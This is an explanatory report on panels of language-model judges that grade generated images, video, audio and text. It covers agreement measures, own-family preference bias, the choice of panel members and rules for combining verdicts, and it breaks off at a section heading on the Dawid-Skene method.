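# Using panels of language models to grade images, audio and model opinions

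## What it means for a panel of models to grade an output

In a panel of language models, several models each grade the same output from another model, and a person or program combines their verdicts into one grade. Each model on the panel is called a judge. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE only compare words with a reference text and so miss much of the meaning. Judges first graded text and now also grade images, video and sound. Grading these requires a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images, and sometimes video, as input) or an audio-language model (one that accepts sound).

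For example, a panel of three vision-language models might grade a picture that an image generator made from the prompt "three red cups on a blue table." The picture shows three red cups in a row and a fourth mostly hidden behind them. Each model receives the picture, the prompt, and written instructions with the criteria and the scale. Each returns a grade and a short reason as text, usually in a fixed format that a program can read. Two models count three cups and pass the picture, while the third counts four and fails it. The picture passes by majority vote, which is wrong because a person who looks closely can see four cups.

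Real exchanges look much like this. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how well image generators depict things from different cultures, showed the judge a generated picture beside a grid of four real ones from Wikipedia. The judge returned a similarity rating from 1 to 5 with an explanation. For text, only the content of the package changes. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the plans that AI agents make for calling software tools. The judges received the user's request, the list of available tools and the proposed sequence of calls. They scored each of four criteria 0, 0.5 or 1 and justified each score in a sentence. The judges in a panel normally work separately, as in *GPBam* (2026), where three models from three developers each graded the same German law-exam essays.

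### The forms of grading

In single-output grading, the judge gives one output a score or a pass/fail verdict without comparing it to another. The cups picture was graded this way. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two pictures made from the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A judge can also rank a larger batch, though that is less common.

Judges tend to be more accurate when they compare two outputs than when they score each one separately. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on the same generated pictures with one small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, and checked its judgments against people's choices. Its accuracy rose from 49.1% with separate scores to 60.5% with pairs, and on edited pictures from 58.3% to 83.7%. Their explanation is that a judge has trouble keeping an absolute scale steady from one picture to the next, and a direct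 comparison does not require such a scale.

Pairwise comparison has its own problems. A judge may prefer one picture even when neither meets the request, so the verdict doesn't show whether either one does. The order of presentation can also sway a judge, so *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) presents every pair to each judge twice, with the positions swapped the second time. Models and people can also disagree about ties. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three vision-language models decided which of two generated pictures gave stronger evidence of a value. Most of the people answered that the two were about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while most of the models did so in 5. In the 30 pairs where most of the people chose the same picture, most of the models also chose that picture 22 times.

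In grading against a reference, the judge also receives an example of a good answer or a picture of what the output should show. This can be combined with any of the other forms of grading. References make some questions nearly routine. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a judge that checked 100 pictures agreed with human annotators on 98% of verdicts about whether the picture showed the right subject, and on 94.5% of those about finer details of context. But a reference can also mislead a judge, because a good output need not resemble it. Verma and colleagues found that showing two strong judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, the correct tool sequence lowered their agreement with a rule-based scorer by 3.9 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively. Both judges marked down sequences that would have worked but ran in a different order. Replacing the reference with one from an unrelated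 task did not change Gemini's agreement with the scorer on medium and hard items. A reference photograph of three red cups could plausibly lead a judge to mark down a picture that arranges its cups differently, though that experiment involved only text.

Checklist grading splits the grade into small yes-or-no questions and counts the yes answers. The questions for the cups are "Are there cups?", "Are there exactly three?", "Is every cup red?", "Is there a table?", "Is it blue?" and "Are the cups on it?" The picture with the hidden cup scores five out of six, or fails if every answer must be yes. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports both kinds of score for difficult image prompts, a strict one that requires every hard question to pass and a relaxed one that gives partial credit. Failing any of the simple questions sets the whole score to zero. On 365 such questions, the paper's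 grading matched the majority of three people 95.3% of the time.

A checklist also shows which part of a grade is unreliable. Judges are often wrong when asked directly whether a picture contains, say, eight blue caps, so Hu, Bell and Zheng have the model locate each cap first. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the inner workings of image generators, compared a vision-language model's labels with a human annotator's and found at least 81% agreement on its questions about colour but only 72% on counting. The model's count was within one object of the annotator's on 96% of the pictures, which is close enough for many purposes but not for checking whether a picture contains three cups or four.

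### Three jobs that look alike

The same models, with much the same prompts and tallies, do three quite different jobs.

Grading an output can mean grading text about a picture or a recording. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of some cups and writes "there are four cups". The judge grades that sentence, and may hardly need the photograph if it has a reference answer. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a judge that mostly works this way, across images, sound and video. It returns a score from 0 to 5, a type of error and a reason. One question asked how many epochs a chart's axis showed and what their names were. A model correctly answered four but made up all four names. The judge gave the answer a 3 and labelled the error "hallucination".

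A panel can also grade the picture or recording itself, as it did with the generated cups. The judge then has no written description to rely on, so if it misses the hidden cup, nothing else in its input will correct the mistake.

The remaining job is to ask models for an opinion, such as whether red cups look better than blue ones or whether schools should allow image generators. A poll of models tallies many models' answers to a question that has no agreed right answer. The tally can describe the models accurately, but it can't be right or wrong about the cups, and no human labels (people's verdicts on the same outputs) could show it to be mistaken.

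Much of the published evidence concerns text about media. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* observes that existing tests of judges, and efforts to train them, still largely deal with text written in response to images. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) makes a similar complaint. This matters because skill at one grading job carries over poorly to another. *Judge Anything*, by Pu, Wang and colleagues, tested five models, all now old, on grading both text and media. The best of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a checklist, agreed with people on 75% of pairs when the outputs were text and on 64% when they were pictures, video or sound. For scores from 1 to 5, its correlation with people fell from 0.82 to 0.59. This report therefore states which job each study below tested.

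Even when models grade only pictures, their accuracy depends a good deal on the question. The 95.3% in *GenOlympiad* is for questions with checkable answers. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, judges had to pick which of two pictures people would prefer. The best judge tested, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 74.4% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. That test was deliberately hard because it excluded pairs on which nine models almost all gave the same verdict, so a judge's accuracy on everyday pairs is probably higher.

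### Why add more judges

A single judge may favour the first of two outputs, a certain style, or outputs of its own model or its maker's other models beyond what their quality justifies (own-family preference). *Who judges the judges?* (2026) gives biases of this sort as the reason for the move to panels, which Verga and colleagues popularised in 2024. A single judge's verdicts also vary from run to run on identical input. Adding judges can reduce these problems, but only if the judges are right more often than wrong on the kind of picture at hand and tend to make mistakes on different pictures (low error correlation). If each of three judges is right about 80% of pictures and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If all three are wrong on the same pictures, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge.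 On pictures so difficult that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

Random variation seems to be the smallest part of the problem. A developer can remove most of it by asking one judge several times and taking the majority answer, but this improves results only slightly. For the easier questions in *GenOlympiad*, asking three times instead of once raised agreement with people from 94.7% to 95.3%. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, using nine votes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%, the largest gain of any judge tested, while the Qwen3-VL models showed no measurable gain. These judges repeat most of their errors when asked again, so a panel can do much better than one judge only if its models make different errors.

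### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters return the same verdict. It is simple to understand but can be misleading, because two raters who pass most items will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose a judge and a person each grade 100 pictures of cups. The judge passes 60, the person passes 50, and they agree on 80. Those totals fix the rest:

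| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the two graded at random but kept their pass rates, both would pass a picture with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and both would fail it with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.5. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

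κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Conventionally, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is labelled "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) also uses these labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a judge reliable if its kappa with people is above 0.6 and its percent agreement is above 80%. The judge in the example narrowly misses both thresholds.

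Suppose the judge and the person still agree on 80 pictures, but each now passes 90. They both pass 80 and never fail the same picture. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. The judge missed every bad picture the person found, yet percent agreement is still 80%. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) explains that this kind of imbalance can make kappa low even when raw agreement is high. Something similar happened in *AgentJudgeBench*, which graded text. Without a reference, the six judges agreed with one another on 92.6% of verdicts, but their average kappa was only 0.559. The instructions made full marks the default, and *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the high agreement to that rather than to real consensus.

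Rank correlation measures whether the judge and the people put the competing models in the same order. Spearman's version, for n models without ties, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1. With few models, ρ can take only a few values. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compared a judge with people on what four models wrote about scientific figures and reports 0.80, which for four models means that the two orders differed only by a swap of one neighbouring pair. The judge's scores differed from the human scores by 9 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Such uneven differences could easily reverse the order of two models that people score close together.

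A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two vision-language judges scored pictures from eight models at different levels but ranked the models identically. It can also be unclear why one grading method has a higher rank correlation than another. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between their pairwise ranking of image editors and a public ranking based on people's votes, compared with 0.36 for single-output scores. They took most of the single-output scores from other papers, so differences other than the form of grading may have contributed to the gap.

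Ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, also fails to detect a judge that is consistently too harsh. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that marks every text answer 0.3 points too low, whose correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is 0.45. Parthasarathy and colleagues found such a gap in practice when GPT-4o rated which picture better included the requested objects. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings and a kappa of 0.23. A harsh judge can still identify the best image generator if it is equally harsh to all of them, but someone who wants to know whether a particular picture has three cups should check the judge's kappa.

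Even kappa has to be compared with how well people agree with each other. The expert annotators in *Judge's Verdict*, who compared text answers with a reference, reached an average kappa of 0.80 among themselves. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the annotators reached only 0.30, with 54% agreement. The three judges there agreed with one another more often, with 74% agreement and a kappa of 0.55, but their majority verdict had a kappa of just 0.15 with the human majority. The panel's internal agreement alone would have made it seem more dependable than the human annotators.

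## Choosing the judges

In 2024, most developers who used a language model as a judge chose GPT-4, then one of the strongest and most expensive models. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few cheap models could do the job instead. Their panel consisted of three small models from different companies: Command R from Cohere (where the team worked), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. They compared the panel with GPT-4 on six text datasets. In five, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer, and in the sixth they compared pairs of chatbot replies.

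For three of the question sets, the kappas with human labels were:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. But its lead over the best single small judge was only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did better than the panel. Someone who had used only Haiku would have lost very little, but nobody knew beforehand to pick it. Command R was the best single judge on TriviaQA and the worst on HotpotQA, so the panel mostly protected against picking a bad judge.

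GPT-4's poor performance on Natural Questions was also partly due to its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse. Comparing candidate judges with a single prompt can therefore be unfair if the prompt suits only some of them.

Verga and colleagues left the question of how to choose panel members to later work. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) avoided the choice by having all twenty of its models, from eight organisations, write the test, take it and grade it. Each model expanded five short scenarios about personal conflicts into full dilemmas, and all twenty models answered the resulting 100. Each model then compared every answer with one from a fixed reference model, Qwen1.5-32B, in both orders. A group of 102 human raters compared nine of the models,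 and the full panel's ranking was closer to theirs than any single judge's was.

A model's skill at a task was a poor guide to its skill at judging it. Mistral Large ranked fifteenth at writing answers but gave the same verdict in 72.5% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Qwen1.5-32B ranked sixth but did so in only 23.5% of cases. These figures measure consistency rather than agreement with people, but a judge is not much use if swapping the answers changes about three-quarters of its verdicts.

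Twelve of the twenty models also scored themselves higher than the whole panel scored them, but leaving out the self-graded comparisons hardly changed the ranking. The choice of comparison model may have mattered more. Qwen1.5-110B ranked first, although it stood twentieth on a public ranking based on people's votes. Every answer in the test was compared with one from a smaller model in the same family, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this gave Qwen1.5-110B an advantage.

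### Own-family preference

Own-family preference is hard to measure because it includes only favouritism that an output's quality does not justify. When a judge usually picks its own answers over a rival's, the cause is sometimes bias and sometimes that its answers are better. In its survey of recent work, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a study of tasks with checkable answers, where most of the strong judges' preference for their own answers was warranted because the answers were right.

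*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the raw figure can mislead. The study used Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). A judge from each family compared texts from every pair of families. When the judge's own family was in the pair, that family's text came from a different model. A family's "support" from a judge is the share of comparisons the family wins with that judge, counting a tie as half a win.

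| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for the other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Raw preference | +0.160 | −0.004 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Corrected preference | +0.076 | +0.076 |

Comparing different judges on the same texts measures a judge's bias towards its own model family better than the raw figures do. In this comparison, the Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families by the same 7.6 percentage points. The raw figures make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because the panel as a whole rated the Qwen texts the strongest of the four families' and the Yi texts the weakest.

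Judge j's support for family c can be written as 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j,c), where b(c) is the family's general strength and γ(j,c) is what this particular judge adds for that family. With four families, the raw preference for family f is 4/3 × (b(f) + γ(f,f)), which mixes strength with favouritism. The corrected preference is 4/3 × γ(f,f). In this experiment, the raw preference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's texts, so it mostly measured that strength.

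### Measuring the preference in image captions

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, apply the same idea to vision-language models, with a method called Philautia-Eval (*philautia* is Greek for self-love). Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for the same 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions to refer to and once without. That makes 1,296,000 scores, which the method processes as follows:

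1. Average them into a 12 × 12 grid, with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge.
2. Standardise each column: subtract the judge's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Harsh and lenient judges now have the same mean and spread.
3. Standardise each row in the same way. This takes out how good each writer's captions are, as the twelve judges see it.
4. Read the diagonal, where judge and writer are the same model. A value above zero means that the judge rates its own captions more highly than the average judge does.

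All twelve models had values above zero, with and without the reference captions. With references, the values ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had described some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most judges gave this caption a mark below their usual one, but Gemini gave it full marks.

A value of 1 means that a judge's verdict was one standard deviation above the average of all twelve judges' verdicts on the same captions, so it doesn't show how many points the judge added. With twelve judges, no value can exceed √11, or about 3.3. InternVL2.5 is close to that limit, so it was almost alone in its opinion of its own captions, though the gap in marks could still be modest. One unusual judge can also distort a whole row. LLaVA-1.5 marked Qwen2.5-VL's captions very low, which widened the spread of that row,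 and without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL's value would be 0.93 instead of 0.49. Because "quality" here is the judges' own average opinion, a preference that all twelve share counts as quality and can't be detected.

Judges also favoured related models, including some from other makers. Four models built on Qwen judged one another's outputs, and the judge favoured the writer in nine of the twelve possible pairings. One of the four, Molmo, comes from the Allen Institute for AI. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, but Koyama and colleagues could not establish why because the details of proprietary models' training are secret.

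Their remedy is a panel, Pomms, which combines five of the twelve models with weights that they fitted to people's ratings of captions. Without reference captions, Pomms had a preference value of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone and 3.03 for InternVL2.5 alone. The average across all twelve models fell from 1.46 when each model judged its own captions to 0.06 when Pomms judged them. Pomms overcorrected for LLaVA-OneVision, whose value fell from 1.83 to −0.90, which means the panel marked that model's captions lower than the average judge did.

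Koyama and colleagues tried panels of two to seven members and singled out the one whose preference value was closest to zero, so some of that closeness is probably luck. Another panel, the pair of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, scored 1.31, which was worse than GPT-4o alone. Although the chosen panel was fairer than GPT-4o, it was not noticeably better at matching human ratings. Its rank correlation with them was 0.564 on one dataset, compared with 0.561 for GPT-4o, and 0.590 on another, compared with 0.615.

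The judges in this experiment looked at photographs but graded written captions, so they may simply have favored familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues have some evidence for this from their text-only panel, where they measured how predictable each text was to each judge. On average, a judge found a word fragment about twice as probable when it came from a model in its own family as when it came from a model outside it. Taking this into account shrank the family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, and predictability may not be the cause, but it is hard to see how a preference for familiar wording would carry over to the pixels of a generated picture.

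### How large is the effect in text panels?

The 2026 studies disagree on how strongly judges favor their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found corrected preferences of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, positive in all four families. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect. When the panel included a judge from one contestant's family, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family. However, the judges were weak by current standards. They named a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two texts swapped places, and their combined verdict matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time.

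Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, a test of how chatbots handle risks to children, used much stronger judges: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three were also among the models tested. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's general quality, the odds that a judge called a reply unacceptable were about 30% lower if the reply came from its own model family. This could have skewed the results, because Claude Opus carries 70% of the weight in the panel and the two Claude models tested had the lowest failure rates, 2.3% and 7.0%. The team therefore recomputed the results without Opus as a judge. Opus still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 still had a high one, so the leniency was too small to change which models did well.

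Żatuchin found no detectable preference among models for their own descriptions. The data came from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin tested whether each model favoured its own descriptions more than their general appeal would predict. The estimated excess was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had a 97% chance of detecting an excess of five points, so it would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 6.7-point average in *Who Judges Matters*.

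Both results may be right, since one compared a related model's text with another model's and the other compared it with a person's. Żatuchin's five models also date from 2024 or earlier, and only two of them share a maker, which is too few to test whether judges favour related models. Żatuchin also discloses a commercial interest in a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. On present evidence, it seems safest to expect a text panel to favour related models by a few points, and to check for this.

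In Żatuchin's data, the models' bias toward model-written text was a larger problem than their preference for their own output. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over a person's between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. No panel drawn from those five would have removed the bias, because every model had it.

### What is known for generated pictures

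There is much less evidence on whether judges favour pictures that they or related models helped to make. The most direct comes from *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026), in which a vision-language model describes a target picture to an image generator that never sees it. The describer then looks at the result and sends corrections, for up to ten turns. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL were the describers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 were the generators, giving four pairings.

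Three judges rated how similar the pictures were to their targets, from 0 to 10. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL had both played the game. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had not, so it served as a neutral check. All three ranked GPT-5.2 with Gemini first and Qwen3-VL with GPT-Image-1.5 last. So Qwen3-VL ranked its rival's pictures above its own, and GPT-5.2 ranked a pairing with Google's generator above those with OpenAI's.

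This is only partly reassuring about the ranking. A judge can inflate its own side's scores without changing the order, and Hakimov and colleagues did not calculate a corrected preference of the kind described above. The describers also wrote instructions rather than drawing the pictures. People rated only one of the four pairings, GPT-5.2 with GPT-Image-1.5, so there is no human ranking to compare with.

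On that pairing, GPT-5.2 agreed with people more than the neutral judge did. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.56, compared with 0.51 for Claude's and 0.41 for Qwen3-VL's. When the task was to say whether the first or the last picture of a game was closer to the target, the kappas with people were 0.22 for GPT-5.2, 0.11 for Claude and about zero for Qwen3-VL. The human raters, who also wrote the study, reached only 0.29 among themselves. All three judges gave higher ratings than the people did. Excluding GPT-5.2 because it had played would have removed the most accurate judge available, and a judge with little preference for its own family is still not useful if it can't see the differences between pictures.

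### How weak members do harm

Suppose one judge is right about 90% of pictures and two others are right about 60% each, with independent errors. The majority is right if the strong judge has the support of at least one weak one, or if both weak ones are right and outvote it:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

The strong judge alone is right 90% of the time, but the panel formed by adding two other judges is right only 79% of the time. If the judges make mistakes independently, each of the other two must be right more than 75% of the time for the panel to do better than the strong judge alone. If the two always make the same mistakes, they must be right more than 90% of the time, because their two matching votes always decide the result.

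In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) saw something similar in practice. Five models answered questions about 217 short videos. The questions covered eleven kinds of difficulty, such as the order of events, social context and actions that never took place. Judges scored the written answers from 1 to 5, so they too were grading text about media, although they had to watch the videos.

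Liu and Zhang treated the outcome of a debate between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, rather than human ratings, as the most reliable verdict on each answer. The two models had a reference answer but did not see the video. Liu and Zhang measured agreement with this verdict using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. On their five-point scale, scores one point apart get about 94% of full credit and scores four points apart get none.

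They tried GPT-4o alone and then as the head of two panels. In both panels the other members wrote reviews, and GPT-4o read these along with the video and the answer before giving the final score. The averages over the eleven kinds of question are:

| Arrangement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o with reviews from four weaker models | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o with reviews from models selected for reliability | 0.30 |

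The weaker judges contributed little. Video-LLaVA, for example, gave almost every answer a 4. On a second dataset, it gave a 4 to 3,917 of 4,000 answers, and its agreement with the reference ratings was close to zero. Such a judge adds no information to a panel, but its favorable judgments can still influence a model that reads them. Additional training improved Video-LLaVA's agreement only slightly.

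Selecting judges by reliability did not solve this problem. For each kind of question, Liu and Zhang kept only the judges that agreed best with the yardstick, but even those could be weak. For questions about fine-grained actions, the selected models were GPT-4o mini and InternVL2, whose weighted kappas were 0.21 and 0.13. GPT-4o had 0.54 by itself and 0.50 after reading their reviews. The selection also seems to have been incomplete, because on five of the eleven kinds of question, the published figures for the selected and unselected panels are identical to two decimal places. On the other six, selection raised the average from 0.31 to 0.42, still below GPT-4o's 0.47.

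GPT-4o probably had an advantage, because it was also one of the debaters that produced the standard the judges were measured against. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred because the panel's judgments were less like GPT-4o's, rather than less accurate. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models judge video. However, adding small, cheap models to a strong judge can still make its verdicts less accurate.

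### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to test each candidate alone on human-labelled outputs of the kind the panel will grade, using a prompt that suits it, and to check its kappa and the spread of its scores. General leaderboards are no substitute for this test. Candidates should also meet a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the other candidates, since picking the top three from a poor group failed for video. If one candidate is far ahead of the rest, the calculation above shows roughly how good the others must be to be worth including.

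The next step is to exclude any model that cannot perceive the medium. A model may accept a picture or a video as input without making good use of it. One simple check is to show the judge the wrong picture. If the prompt asks for three red cups and the judge gives a photograph of a dog the same score it gave the original picture, its grades depend on something other than the picture. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score may have the same problem.

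The next step is to list the contestants with their makers and the models they are built on, and to keep related models off the panel where good alternatives exist. The same applies to the model that supplies any reference outputs. Often there are no good alternatives, because a handful of companies make most of the strongest models. In that case, the panel can keep the related judges and measure their effect by comparing each one's grades for its own family with the other judges' grades for the same outputs, and by recomputing the ranking without it. If the order of the contestants changes, the results should include both rankings. Among candidates of similar accuracy, it also helps to choose a judge whose mistakes differ from those of the other members.

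The last step is to compare the panel with its best member alone, on labelled outputs not used in the selection, and to compare their costs. The saving that Verga and colleagues reported came from using small models. At their prices, grading 10,000 answers with 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output each would have cost $33.50 with the panel and $260 with GPT-4 Turbo. Three judges at GPT-4 Turbo's price would have cost $780. A panel of strong models is therefore worth its extra cost only if it agrees with people more closely than the single judge does or, as with Pomms, treats the contestants more fairly.

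## Combining the judges' verdicts

Once the judges have graded an output, someone has to turn their verdicts into one. Suppose five judges score a picture 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 out of 5, and a picture needs a 4 to pass. The usual rules disagree about it:

| Rule | Result | Verdict | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 | Fail | Random variation in each judge's score |
| Median | 4 | Pass | One or two wildly wrong scores |
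| Majority vote | 3 of 5 pass it | Pass | Errors by a minority of the judges |
| Minimum | 1 | Fail | Passing a picture with a fault that only one judge noticed |
| Unanimity | 3 of 5 pass it | Fail | The same as the minimum |
| Maximum | 5 | Pass | Rejecting a good picture that most judges misread |

Some of these rules are equivalent. With an odd number of judges, the median reaches the pass mark exactly when a majority passes the picture, and the minimum reaches it exactly when every judge does. The mean differs because it depends on how far apart the scores are. If the lowest score rose from 1 to 4, the mean would rise from 3.2 to 3.8 and the median would stay at 4. The mean uses more information, but a single judge can move it by as much as 0.8 points. The median doesn't show how much the judges disagree. Five scores of 4 have the same median as the scores above, so it's worth recording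 the spread as well.

A shared pass mark works badly if some judges are much harsher than others. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 research papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. Four models rated 80 to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two did so for 7% and 17%. If "weak accept" were the pass mark, a majority vote would mostly reflect the four generous models, and requiring unanimity would mostly reflect the strictest one. Standardising each judge's scores, as Philautia-Eval does, puts the judges on one scale, provided they all graded the same outputs. The developer then has to set a new pass mark, and the judges may still disagree about which outputs are better. Rank correlations between the six models that rated the papers were only 0.15 to 0.66.

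When judges use a checklist, the result can depend on whether the panel votes on each question or on each judge's overall verdict. Suppose three judges check the picture of three red cups, which must pass every question. One judge answers no to "exactly three", another answers no to "every cup red", and the third answers yes to everything. If the panel votes on each question, the picture passes, because every question has at least two yes answers. If each judge reaches a verdict first, the picture fails, because two of the three judges found a fault. Voting on each question is better if objections from a single judge are usually mistakes.

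Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle. If three judges rank three pictures A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A majority vote on each pair then produces no overall winner, so the panel needs another way to rank the pictures, such as counting each picture's wins across many comparisons.

### How many objections should it take?

Majority vote and unanimity differ in how many objections are needed to reject an output. The best number depends on which mistakes the judges make. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that the judges approved more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Majority voting helped only marginally,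 so the researchers proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output.

A calculation shows why a veto suits such lenient judges. Suppose each of five judges approves 96% of correct outputs and catches 25% of wrong ones, with independent errors:

| Objections needed to reject | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unanimity needed to pass) | 76% | 18% |
| 2 | 37% | 1.5% |
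| 3 (majority vote) | 10% | Less than 0.1% |

Here a majority vote catches fewer wrong outputs than a single judge, because three judges must notice the fault and each usually misses it. Requiring every judge to approve an output catches three-quarters of the wrong outputs but rejects nearly a fifth of the correct ones.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, measured this trade-off for unanimous panels. They asked 15 open models to write SQL database queries for 82 requests and picked the six most accurate as judges. The judges graded the 492 queries that these six models had written. To find out which were correct, Ullah and Serwadda ran each query on ten databases and compared the results with those of a query written by a person. They then tried all 63 possible panels of one to six judges, accepting a query only if every member of the panel accepted it.

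The best single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also around 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries, and a little under 60% of the wrong ones. Most panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but they also accepted fewer correct ones. This loss was bound to happen eventually, because another judge can only add objections. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries and erred independently, a unanimous panel would accept only about 22% of them. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the strong judges accepted many of the same wrong queries.

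Performance depended on which models were on the panel as well as how many. Panels with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models often did best, and those with models that were weaker at writing queries tended to do worst. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting or any rule between it and unanimity, so we can't tell from their results whether unanimity was the best choice. Unanimity makes most sense when a wrongly accepted output would do serious harm and a person can review the rejected ones.

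### Weighting judges by accuracy

More accurate judges' votes can be given more weight. If the judges' errors are independent and each judge is as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A judge that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. Suppose the three judges that passed the example picture are each right 60% of the time and the two that failed it are each right 80% of the time. The weights for passing add up to 1.22 and those for failing add up to 2.77, so the weighted vote fails a picture that the simple majority passes.

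Weighting also stops two weak judges from outvoting a strong one. A judge that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, more than two 60% judges combined, so the panel can never do worse than the strong judge alone. But the accuracies have to be measured on outputs with human labels, and small samples make them unreliable. With 50 labelled outputs, the standard error of an accuracy of 80% is almost six percentage points.

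A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a judge tends to approve wrong outputs or reject correct ones. If a judge approves 96% of correct outputs and 75% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an output is correct by only 0.96 / 0.75 = 1.28, while its objection multiplies the odds that the output is wrong by 0.25 / 0.04 = 6.25. If correct and wrong outputs are equally common and the judges err independently, one objection outweighs seven approvals from such judges. It is therefore better to estimate each judge's error rate separately for correct and wrong outputs.

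### The Dawid-Skene method

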